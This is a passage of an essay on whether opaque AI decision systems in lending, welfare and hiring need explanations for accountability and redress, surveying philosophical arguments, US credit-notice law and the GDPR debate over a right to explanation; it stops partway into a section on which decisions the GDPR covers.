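# Accountability and Trust in Opaque AI Systems: Whether Explanation Is Needed

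## Opaque systems, explanations and accountability

Banks, employers, public agencies and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or release from custody. Typically the system computes a score or prediction from recorded facts about a person, and an official or another program acts on the result. *Opacity* means that the people concerned cannot find out how the system reached its output. It affects the *decision-subject* (the person the decision is about) and often the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system). For example, a bank that buys a scoring model from a vendor may know little more about how it works than the bank's customers do.

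Someone who cannot tell why a lender turned her down may be unable to get a wrong decision corrected, and a public that cannot see how such decisions are made may have no good reason to trust them. Lawmakers and researchers have often proposed explanations as a remedy for both problems. Whether people need explanations depends on why a system is opaque and on what counts as an explanation.

### Where opacity comes from

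In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from many past examples instead of a programmer writing them. The sources are deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of the learned models. Disclosure, usually the first remedy people propose, fully addresses only secrecy.

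In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) adapt Burrell's scheme and divide secrecy into two kinds. People may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know about it but have no access to how it works. Companies withhold their methods to protect trade secrets and because applicants who knew the methods might game them, changing the traits the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. These motives aren't specific to AI, since a lender could keep a paper checklist secret for the same reasons, and publishing the checklist would end the secrecy.

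Publication does much less for people who lack technical training. An applicant who cannot program gains nothing from a lender's source code, and Selbst and Barocas doubt that basic programming training would always be enough. Disclosure helps her only if it reaches someone who can use it on her behalf, such as an expert witness or a regulator's technical staff. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes the stronger claim that even a credit applicant who had the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would have nothing to act on until someone connected them to her own case.

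A model can be too complex to understand even when experts have full access to it. Selbst and Barocas call this *inscrutability*, meaning that the rules are so numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them by inspection. They relate it to four mathematical properties. In a linear model, equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model's dimensionality is the number of variables it takes in. A person could easily work out in their head a credit score that rose by a fixed amount with every extra €100 of income, but not one that rose with income for tenants, fell with it for the recently self-employed, jumped at certain ages and drew on 300 other variables. A model passes the test that Selbst and Barocas take from the computer scientist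 Zachary Lipton if a person can work through it mentally and arrive at the right output. Many credit models in use may pass, at least for specialists, since Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough.

Selbst and Barocas also describe a problem that remains even when a model is fully legible. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Anyone can read such a rule, but nobody can say why it holds or whether it is a fair basis for treating people differently. Selbst and Barocas call such models *nonintuitive* and expect machine learning to produce many of them, because people value it for finding patterns that humans miss.

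### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender approves applicants whose chance of repayment its model estimates at 0.80 or higher. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.76. Her file records a monthly income of €2,100, but she earns €2,600. If the file had shown €2,500 or more, with everything else unchanged, the model would have approved her. Neither she nor the lender knows that anything has gone wrong, because she hasn't seen the file and the lender doesn't know her actual income.

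*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be right or wrong. For a lender that wants to lend to people who will repay, a decision is *normatively correct* if it matches what the applicant would really do. ("Normative" refers here only to the lender's own aims, which others might criticise.) Nobody can observe future repayment, so the lender uses a probability and a threshold, and accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches the one the lender would reach by applying that threshold to the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's true circumstances.

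The lender has neither of those true values, only a trained model and a file. It should approve when *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.80, where *x* is the applicant's true circumstances and *p* is the true probability of repayment. It actually approves when *p̂*(*x̃*) ≥ 0.80, where *x̃* is the recorded circumstances and *p̂* is the model's estimate. Errors can enter through the model or the data. In this case the error is in the data, which record €2,100 instead of €2,600. If the model is sound, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. It remains unknown whether the applicant would have repaid, and so whether the refusal was also normatively incorrect.

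### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can be about a system or about one decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, use credit scoring to show the difference. Before anyone applies, a lender can describe its system in general terms, including the kinds of data it uses, the purpose of the score and the consequences of a low one. After a decision, the lender can also give the reasons for it, including the data considered and the weight given to each item. Explaining a specific decision is normally impossible in advance because the decision has not yet been made. The exception is when the lender has fully disclosed a simple model, which lets people work out their own results beforehand.

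The hypothetical lender could state on its website that it estimates the chance of repayment from income, debts and payment history. That would be true, but it wouldn't help the applicant find the error in her file. A letter telling her that her score was 0.76 and that a recorded income of €2,100 had lowered it would be more useful. Computer scientists call the general kind of explanation *global* and the case-specific kind *local*, and the two can emphasize different factors. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight across all cases, while credit history decides a particular one.

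*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reserves the word "explanation" for local explanations, which concern individual decisions. An explanation should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced the output, and it might answer any of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases come out differently? An answer to the second question is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, an applicant might be told, "With a monthly income of €2,500, you would have been approved." Software can generate such statements even for complex models, though they vary in how accurately they reflect the model's behavior.

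All of these answers give causes. A person who has just been refused a loan may instead want a reason why the refusal was right, which is usually called a *justification*. Górski illustrates the difference with a judge. Litigants expect her to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not an account of which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. Górski thinks that a bank owes its customers the same kind of justification, and that a list of model weights is closer to an account of the judge's neurons.

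Writers disagree about how explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a looser definition from a survey, in which a justification shows why a decision is a good one and may or may not do so by showing how it came about. Under the looser definition, a lender that cannot explain a refusal could still justify it by showing that the applicant's debts made the loan imprudent, however the model reached the same result. A lender could also explain a refusal without justifying it. In the invented case, the explanation could be completely accurate, since the low recorded income did cause the refusal, but it would justify nothing because the figure was false.

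People also want explanations for practical reasons. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four functions: identifying what influenced the outcome, defending the standards behind it, telling the affected person how to have it corrected or reviewed, and naming who approved it and who supervises the approver. An explanation can serve one of these functions without serving the others. The refused applicant might benefit more from the name of someone with the power to amend her file than from any account of the model.

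### Accountability as a relation

People ordinarily use "accountability" as loosely as "explanation". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposed a narrow definition that much of the later work on algorithms has adopted. He defines accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

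Bovens argues that without the last element, the possibility of consequences, an actor is only handing out information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get wrongs repaired without any power to punish. He also distinguishes transparency from accountability, since transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A lender that published its whole model but answered to nobody would be transparent and unaccountable. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, makes explicit the standards by which the forum judges, which Bovens leaves implicit. For the refused loan, these might include the lender's own threshold and a duty to keep accurate files.

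Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, turn the definition into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Even in the small invented case, the first question is hard to answer if an outside agency supplied the income figure and a vendor built the model. The lender can point to the agency, the agency to an employer's return, and everyone to the computer. Cooper and colleagues call these evasions the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them answers for it, and the *computer as scapegoat*. Both terms come from a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of their co-authors. An institution can settle the question by designating who is accountable. As Cooper and colleagues note, the accountable party need not have directly caused the harm; it may be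 the one with the money to pay or the capacity to give an account.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to "explain and justify" its conduct. The lender's conduct includes choosing the model, setting the threshold at 0.80 and relying on an income figure that nobody had checked. It could answer for all of that while the model's arithmetic stayed opaque. The definition leaves open whether a forum should accept such an answer, though Cooper and colleagues report that advocates of Bovens's framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary, but not sufficient, for accountability.

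### Redress, contestation and recourse

*Redress* is the correction of a wrong decision, or compensation for it. *Contestation* is one way to get redress, in which the decision-subject challenges the decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. *Recourse*, as computer scientists use the word, means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the first decision was correct, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that it was wrong. The technical literature on recourse is large, and the literature on contestation is much smaller. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a formal definition of contestation, but add that deployers have little incentive to give people evidence for a challenge.

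The same explanation can support either recourse or contestation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a monthly income of €2,500 would have secured the loan. As recourse, this means earning €400 a month more than her file shows and applying again, which is useless advice if she already earns €2,600. But she can compare the explanation with her payslip, see that the file must be wrong, and contest the refusal. To prove her point, she then needs *evidence access*, the ability to obtain the data, outputs or test results that would show the decision to be wrong. She could start with a copy of her file.

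### Trust, and two separate questions

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system or an institution. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system or institution deserves that trust. People may trust a lender whose files are full of mistakes and distrust a careful one. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, so an observer can record how often it happens and whether that is too often or too seldom.

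Explanations can raise or lower trust. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list greater trust as a benefit of explanation, but they also cite research in which access to an explanation lowered observers' trust in some decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, a commentary on European law, warns that explanations generated by software after the fact only approximate what the model did, and so may create misplaced trust. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has done any good. Audits can provide evidence of trustworthiness without explanations. A *performance audit* uses a system's outputs and outcomes to examine how well it does over many cases, and a *bias audit* compares those results between groups.

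A demand for explanation tends to merge two questions. The first is whether a person affected by a decision needs an explanation to obtain redress. Redress concerns one person and one decision, and the test is whether someone corrects a wrong outcome. The second is whether the public needs explanations before it has reason for confidence in the institutions that use these systems. Public confidence concerns thousands of decisions, most of which nobody disputes. The two questions may have different answers. Auditors could show that a lender's model predicts repayment very well across all its customers, and public confidence in it might be well founded, while an applicant whose file lists the wrong income still has no loan. Or the lender could correct her file and approve her the next morning, and outsiders would learn nothing about how it treats everyone else.

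## The argument that accountability requires explanation

Many philosophers and lawyers think that a lender owes a refused applicant an explanation, and that a lender unable to give one should not be using its model. The reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. A decision is accountable only if the person it affects can challenge it on its merits.
2. She can do that only if she knows the grounds of the decision.
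3. An opaque system does not reveal its grounds.
4. So institutions must either explain opaque systems or not use them for serious decisions.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that serious decisions ought to be accountable, but few people dispute that. A bigger problem is that "grounds" is ambiguous. It can mean an institution's reasons for a decision, such as its rule and its evidence, or the path by which a model got from a person's file to a score. Premise 2 is most plausible in the first sense, because challengers attack reasons, while Premise 3 is most plausible in the second, because nobody can follow the path in a complex model. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that an institution that cannot trace the path cannot give its reasons either.

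### The right to challenge

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made an early case for premise 1 in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which examined government agencies' use of automated decisions about matters such as welfare benefits. US law generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes such benefits away. Citron argued that automation was undermining both, because notices gave no usable reason and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. Programmers also changed policy, often by accident, when they turned written rules into code. She proposed that systems keep audit trails of the rules applied in each case, and that hearing officers be required to explain any reliance on a system's output.

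Citron's argument doesn't apply to a private bank, because the constitutional guarantee of due process doesn't bind it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, covers private institutions too. She starts from a person's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent her interests to decision-makers and to further them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. Decision-makers there have authority over other people but know their interests and values only imperfectly, and they may also abuse their power. Someone who cannot escape such an institution must at least be able to conform to its rules and correct its errors.

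One objection is that a decision-maker can be accountable to somebody other than the person affected. Bovens's definition allows for this, since the forum in it may be a parliament or an audit office. Lazar (2022) bases a theory on this idea in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that AI gives some people new power over others, and that they often use it to govern, as when a benefits agency allocates welfare or a social media company polices speech. In his view, governing power must not only serve good ends but also be exercised by the right people in the right way. Citizens must be able to find out whether it is, which Lazar calls the *publicity requirement*. He supports this requirement by comparing political authorisation with consent, arguing that authorising someone to use power in secret is like agreeing to an act without knowing what it is. He concludes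 that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

The duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the political community and only partly to the decision-subject. An institution can meet it without explaining every decision, as long as it could explain them on request, and an explanation of the whole system is often enough. Most of the literature has instead focused on explanations to decision-subjects, as Strandburg (2019) observes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*.

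Lazar's theory shows that premise 1 is too narrow as a definition of accountability, but the premise remains plausible as an account of what an institution owes to one person. Public oversight mostly looks for patterns across many cases, so an audit office might never notice that one applicant's file lists the wrong income. The applicant knows her salary and has a motive to check the file.

### Whether a challenger needs the grounds

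Someone who doesn't know the grounds for a decision has to guess what to dispute. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that people may accept all the facts in their file and still object to the reasoning. A copy of the file won't help them, and neither will figures on the system's overall performance.

The main objection is that evidence of a wrong can be enough for accountability, even without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer explained the rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, used this limited evidence to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal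 Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs the employer's reasons to see that there is something to contest.

That is a good reply, but it supports expert help at least as strongly as explanation. Behm's father managed without an explanation, and a young man who had an explanation but no lawyer might have done nothing. Vredenburgh accepts part of this and includes free experts and advocates in the right she defends. A later section discusses how far evidence can replace explanation.

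Even when people need to know the grounds for a decision to challenge it, a general account may be enough. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year, which overstated what seasonal and casual workers had earned in their lean periods. According to Vredenburgh, campaigners publicised the method, and people could then get false debts corrected without a detailed account of their own case. But this method can be described in a sentence, which may not be possible for a model with hundreds of interacting variables.

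### Whether explanations can supply the grounds

Premise 3 is true almost by definition of an unexplained opaque system, but it is an open question whether institutions can explain such a system's decisions. Vredenburgh thinks they usually can, at a high level. A common technique is to build a second, simpler model with explicit rules and check how well its outputs match the first model's on new cases. The lender can then use the simple model to explain decisions made with the complex one. Vredenburgh concedes that for some systems the simple rules will be very abstract and somewhat inaccurate, and she takes seriously the worry that they would give people an illusion of understanding.

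Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that even accurate explanations often leave out what people need. Counterfactual explanations explain an event, at least in part, by naming a *difference-maker*, a factor without which it would not have happened. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. The bank may treat loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, which seems fair enough. Or loan history may count only because it correlates with wealth, in which case the rule could entrench inequality. To know which, she needs the reason why loan history counts. Taylor argues that a model has no reasons to give, and compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

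The bank has reasons even if the model does not. Taylor acknowledges this, but adds that companies often hide their reasons too. A court or legislature can remedy that by ordering disclosure. The case is harder if the bank discloses everything and its only reason for counting loan history is that it predicted repayment in past data. The dispute is then about whether prediction alone is a good enough reason to refuse someone, and more detail about the model won't settle it.

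*The Case Against Explainability* reaches a similar result by a different route. It identifies four purposes for which legal systems make officials give reasons:

- Reasons improve decisions, because an official who must write them down deliberates more carefully and avoids what she could not defend.
- They help people to appeal.
- They treat people as autonomous agents.
- They strengthen the authority of whoever decides.

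*The Case Against Explainability* argues that machine explanations serve only the last of these well. A model does not deliberate and has no reputation to protect, so the prospect of having to explain an output does not improve it. Explanations serve appeals poorly because current techniques produce rough approximations, which specialists treat as clues and laypeople struggle to understand. The deployer is often an adversary of the person affected by the decision, and so has a motive to choose a misleading explanation. The paper also expresses doubt that a machine's explanation can show respect for a person's autonomy, though it leaves that question to others.

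Such explanations may be too effective at strengthening authority. The paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. It also cites an early study which found that the language model GPT-4 could write coherent explanations even when its answers were wrong.

The claim about deliberation is weaker than it looks. People choose the model, set the threshold and answer the complaints, and if they had to send reasons to every refused customer, they might pick a model whose reasons they can defend. *The Case Against Explainability* accepts that explanation may affect designers and deployers in this way, but supposes that the effect is weak and gives no evidence either way.

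### Justifying the target, the data and the threshold

An institution may be able to give many of its reasons without explaining how the model reached its output. A lender, for example, can try to defend its choice of prediction target, data and approval threshold in ordinary language.

Critics can also attack such choices in ordinary language. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) collects cases in which the target was the problem. The cost of a patient's care may be a poor guide to how much care she needs, and a school's past results are not the best predictor of one pupil's grades. Critics can make these objections without examining the inside of a model. They can object to the data in the same way. Lazar suggests that internet browsing history should not affect creditworthiness, and a list of data sources is enough to show whether it might.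 As for the threshold, if the lender's estimates are accurate, about three in four of the applicants who score 0.76 would repay. The lender should be able to say why it is willing to turn them all away.

Buijsman describes similar disclosure schemes, which also cover a system's performance, its biases and how well human oversight works. These let people protest against a system as a whole. Lazar wants to know more, including whether a small change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether the developer chose arbitrarily among equally good models that would have treated the same person differently. Testers can answer both questions by running models many times, without understanding how they work. Lazar also asks whether a model relies on a correlation where the decision calls for a cause, for instance where it matters if a bad outcome would be the person's own fault. But that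 is hard to establish without some insight into what the model is using.

So an institution can justify much of its system without explaining its model, but that does not justify how it treated a particular person. Even if the target is sensible, the data suitable and the threshold reasonable, that person's file may list the wrong income.

### Explain it or do not use it

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is a strong claim that its best-known defenders accept only with conditions. Vredenburgh holds that a right exists only if it protects a weighty interest, nothing else protects that interest better, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. She admits that the burden is a serious difficulty, because simple explanations are easy to provide but may be useless, while explanations tailored to each person may be too burdensome. She proposes combining high-level rules with free expert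 help of the kind that welfare caseworkers used to provide. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, applicants received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form was missing.

Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure only when the stakes are high, the procedure allocates harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to follow its rules. She would accept more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, as an employer does with jobs.

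*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that people have no such right in most cases, because an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what they want from it. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The frequency of these cases is an empirical question, and it may well differ between a bank with good records and a benefits agency with bad ones. Taylor also doubts that there is a right to an explanation and recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, but admits that it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

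In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz object specifically to the appeal to self-advocacy. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. In some fields, decision-makers discover the right criteria only as they go, so they cannot state them in advance. Choosing the head of a research laboratory might be an example. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full explanations in such fields would make decisions worse. They still think institutions sometimes owe full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

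Buijsman argues that institutions need not choose between explaining an opaque system and giving it up. In his view, an institution must be able to explain its final decision, but an opaque system can contribute to that decision without being part of the explanation. In one of his examples, software suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. In another, a health insurer's system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance and can give reasons for any rejection.

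This arrangement removes most, but not all, of the difficulty for people whose claims the insurer rejects. The employee still could not tell a claimant why the system held her claim for review but paid her neighbour's at once. If such delays fell mostly on one group, they would be a serious problem in themselves.

### The double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. In a 2019 paper on whether algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues reviewed evidence that people often cannot say accurately why they decided as they did. They argued that some proposals for explainable AI demand an unrealistic level of transparency. They concluded that explanations of algorithms should cite aims and evidence, as a loan officer's explanations do, and should not try to describe a model's inner architecture.

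According to Taylor, a critic of the right to explanation, taking the case for it seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers. She does not think this refutes the right, but it does raise the burden of proof on its defenders. Karlan and Kugelberg say that those defenders demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of science policy, and that nothing warrants the distinction.

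One answer is that there is no double standard. Lazar argues that the explanations he has in mind concern which procedure an institution followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. These explanations never depended on access to anyone's private motives, and both human and automated bureaucracies can document them. Vredenburgh also applies her right to explanation to every opaque bureaucracy. Her opening example involves no algorithm. It is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man goes to his death without learning the charge against him.

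Vredenburgh adds that algorithms should meet requirements at least as strict as those for people, partly because software can produce explanations with little effort. That is true of a single explanation, but Huang and Grote show why a person who suspects discrimination may need a great many. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted had she been a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. To rule out discrimination, one would have to check every combination of suspect characteristics, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, reaching 1,023 for ten characteristics with one alternative each.

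Taylor reports that in 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh openly defended a double standard, holding that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. One reason to ask more of these systems is their scale. Lazar points to COMPAS, a program that helps US courts decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, more than any single judge could, by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Another reason is that machines make mistakes people don't expect. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. People have a rough idea of how a tired or prejudiced official goes wrong, so they can manage with less explanation of human decisions.

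Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. A deployer can run the same loan application again with one fact changed, but can't do this with a loan officer who remembers the first version. However, a loan officer's explanation, even if it is partly a rationalisation, gives others something to argue with. If an applicant refutes the stated reason, the officer has to find a better one or change her mind, whereas the model's score doesn't change until someone intervenes.

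The comparison with humans therefore counts against demanding a full account of a model's workings, but not against asking for the rule, the evidence and the name of whoever is responsible. Institutions ought to provide those when people make the decisions too.

### Three test cases

Suppose a school has 100 places and 300 qualified applicants, and fills the places by a public draw. Nobody can say why one child won and another lost. A family that lost can't challenge the result on its merits, because merit played no part in it. Yet the draw is accountable if parents can check that every eligible name was entered and that nobody tampered with the draw. This is a counterexample to premise 1, because accountability here requires only that families can challenge the procedure.

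A lottery still requires openness about the procedure. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 residents at random, in secret and without keeping a record, to serve as litter constables. The next day none of them can prove their authority to anyone, and Lazar concludes that they have none. The draw may have been fair, but no one can tell. A credit model, unlike a lottery, is supposed to sort people by how likely they are to repay, so those who lose out can also ask whether it sorted them correctly.

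The second case is a correct decision that nobody can explain. Vaassen (2022) notes in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque systems can be reliable and still give the people affected no insight into their results. Suppose another applicant to the hypothetical lender has an accurate file and a true repayment chance of 0.70, and the model estimates exactly that and refuses her. There is no error to correct, so an explanation would not help her obtain redress. She might have a different complaint. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people certain *duties of consideration*, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties.

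People accept some medical treatments even though nobody understands why they work. Lazar replies that medicine has features that much automated decision-making lacks. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients usually have good grounds to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. By contrast, if a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts rearrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

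The applicant with the accurate file cannot tell her situation from that of the applicant whose file understates her income, because each knows only that the lender refused her. Any right to have a refusal checked must therefore cover both, even though only one will benefit. But a copy of the file would be enough to tell these two cases apart, so the check need not be an explanation.

In the last case, the decision is wrong but the explanation is clear. The lender with the wrong income on file might write, "If your debts had been €3,000 lower, you would have been approved." That could be true and easy to understand, but the applicant would not learn from it that the problem was her recorded income. Huang and Grote make the same point with an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose debt-to-income ratio is recorded incorrectly. Such errors tend to be random, so the bank cannot ensure that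 its explanation will include the wrong figure. Huang and Grote think the bank would do better to ask her whether its record is correct.

A clear explanation can sometimes show that a prediction is wrong, but only to a reader who knows enough to notice. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. That makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which the usual danger is too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. A doctor who knew his history could see the mistake at once, but Yaojun could see it only if he already knew why a vegan diet can cause fatigue and why that reason doesn't apply to someone with his condition.

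## Rights to an explanation in statute

American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone used machine learning to judge credit. The European Union has broader rights, which cover automated decisions in any field, but for years lawyers disagreed about whether they included a right to an explanation. In both places, people can demand something from the institution that made a decision about them, but how much this helps someone whose file is wrong depends on the details of the law.

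### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Congress passed it in 1974 and added a right to reasons two years later. A lender that takes *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan, must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected this requirement to discourage discrimination and teach people about their credit. It also expected that lenders would sometimes act on misinformation, which a statement of reasons would give the applicant a chance to correct.

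Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to tell the applicant that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must describe factors the lender considered, and that a list of more than four is unlikely to be helpful. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must state it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

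The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An American notice therefore gives some of the causes of a refusal but does not justify it.

Suppose the hypothetical lender that recorded an income of €2,100 instead of €2,600 were in the United States. It could give the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the sample reasons in Regulation B. The applicant would then know to look at her income, but the notice need not include the recorded figure, so she might conclude that her real income was too low. She would be better off if the error had come from a credit bureau, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act would then require the lender to name the bureau, and she could get a free copy of her report and dispute it.

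Lenders also have some freedom to decide which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for systems that award points for each factor. An applicant might get 50 points for income, 80 for payment history and 60 for existing debts, a total of 190, when the lender requires 200. Under one method, the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed. If they averaged 75, 78 and 50, she fell short of them on income alone, so income is the reason. Under the other method, the lender compares her with all applicants. If they averaged 55, 92 and 58, she fell short by 12 points on payment history and 5 on income, so payment history is the main reason. Either notice would be lawful, but she would check different records depending on which one she received.

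A complex model makes it harder to give reasons for a refusal, because it has no separate points to compare and the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. This position applies the philosophers' "explain it or do not use it" to lending. The circular also warned that many techniques for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. A later section discusses whether such techniques are accurate enough for legal purposes.

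In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the CFPB said that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample form when that item does not reflect the actual reason for its decision. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details of the purchases that counted against her. The rule does not stop lenders from using factors that make no intuitive sense, but it requires them to disclose those factors, which may deter lenders that would be embarrassed to do so.

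Guidance of this kind is easy to revoke, and in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. But lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whether or not a circular is in force, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. Changing it would take an act of Congress or a formal rulemaking. States can add to the duty, as Colorado did with a 2026 statute that a later section covers alongside audit laws.

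### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

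Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and to information about its significance and envisaged consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds. None of the three mentions an explanation, but Recital 71 includes "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but are not binding.

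In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs related to its predictions, including which features mattered most and whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Their paper attracted much attention from computer scientists, who had few ways to produce such explanations for complex models.

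Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right existed. The European Parliament had wanted to put the right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version moved it to a recital, which they took as a sign that lawmakers had left it out of the binding text on purpose. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only require a general account of the system, because they apply when an organisation obtains data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 uses the same words and so, in their view, requires the same thing. They also read the phrase "envisaged consequences" as referring to the future. They concluded that people had a right to be informed about how a system works in general, and that lawmakers should add a right to explanation if they wanted one.

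The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in a 2017 article. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should be judged by whether it helps her exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations were as separate as Wachter and colleagues supposed. If a system always gives the same output for the same data, someone with a complete description of the system and her own data can work out why she got her result.

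The argument from drafting history was strong, since it is hard to read a right to an explanation into an article after lawmakers had removed it. But under the narrow reading, Article 22 oddly gave people a right to contest decisions without any right to learn how the organisation had reached them.

### Which decisions the GDPR covers

People can claim information about an automated decision only if the decision was automated. Companies have often denied that it was by pointing to a human somewhere in the process.

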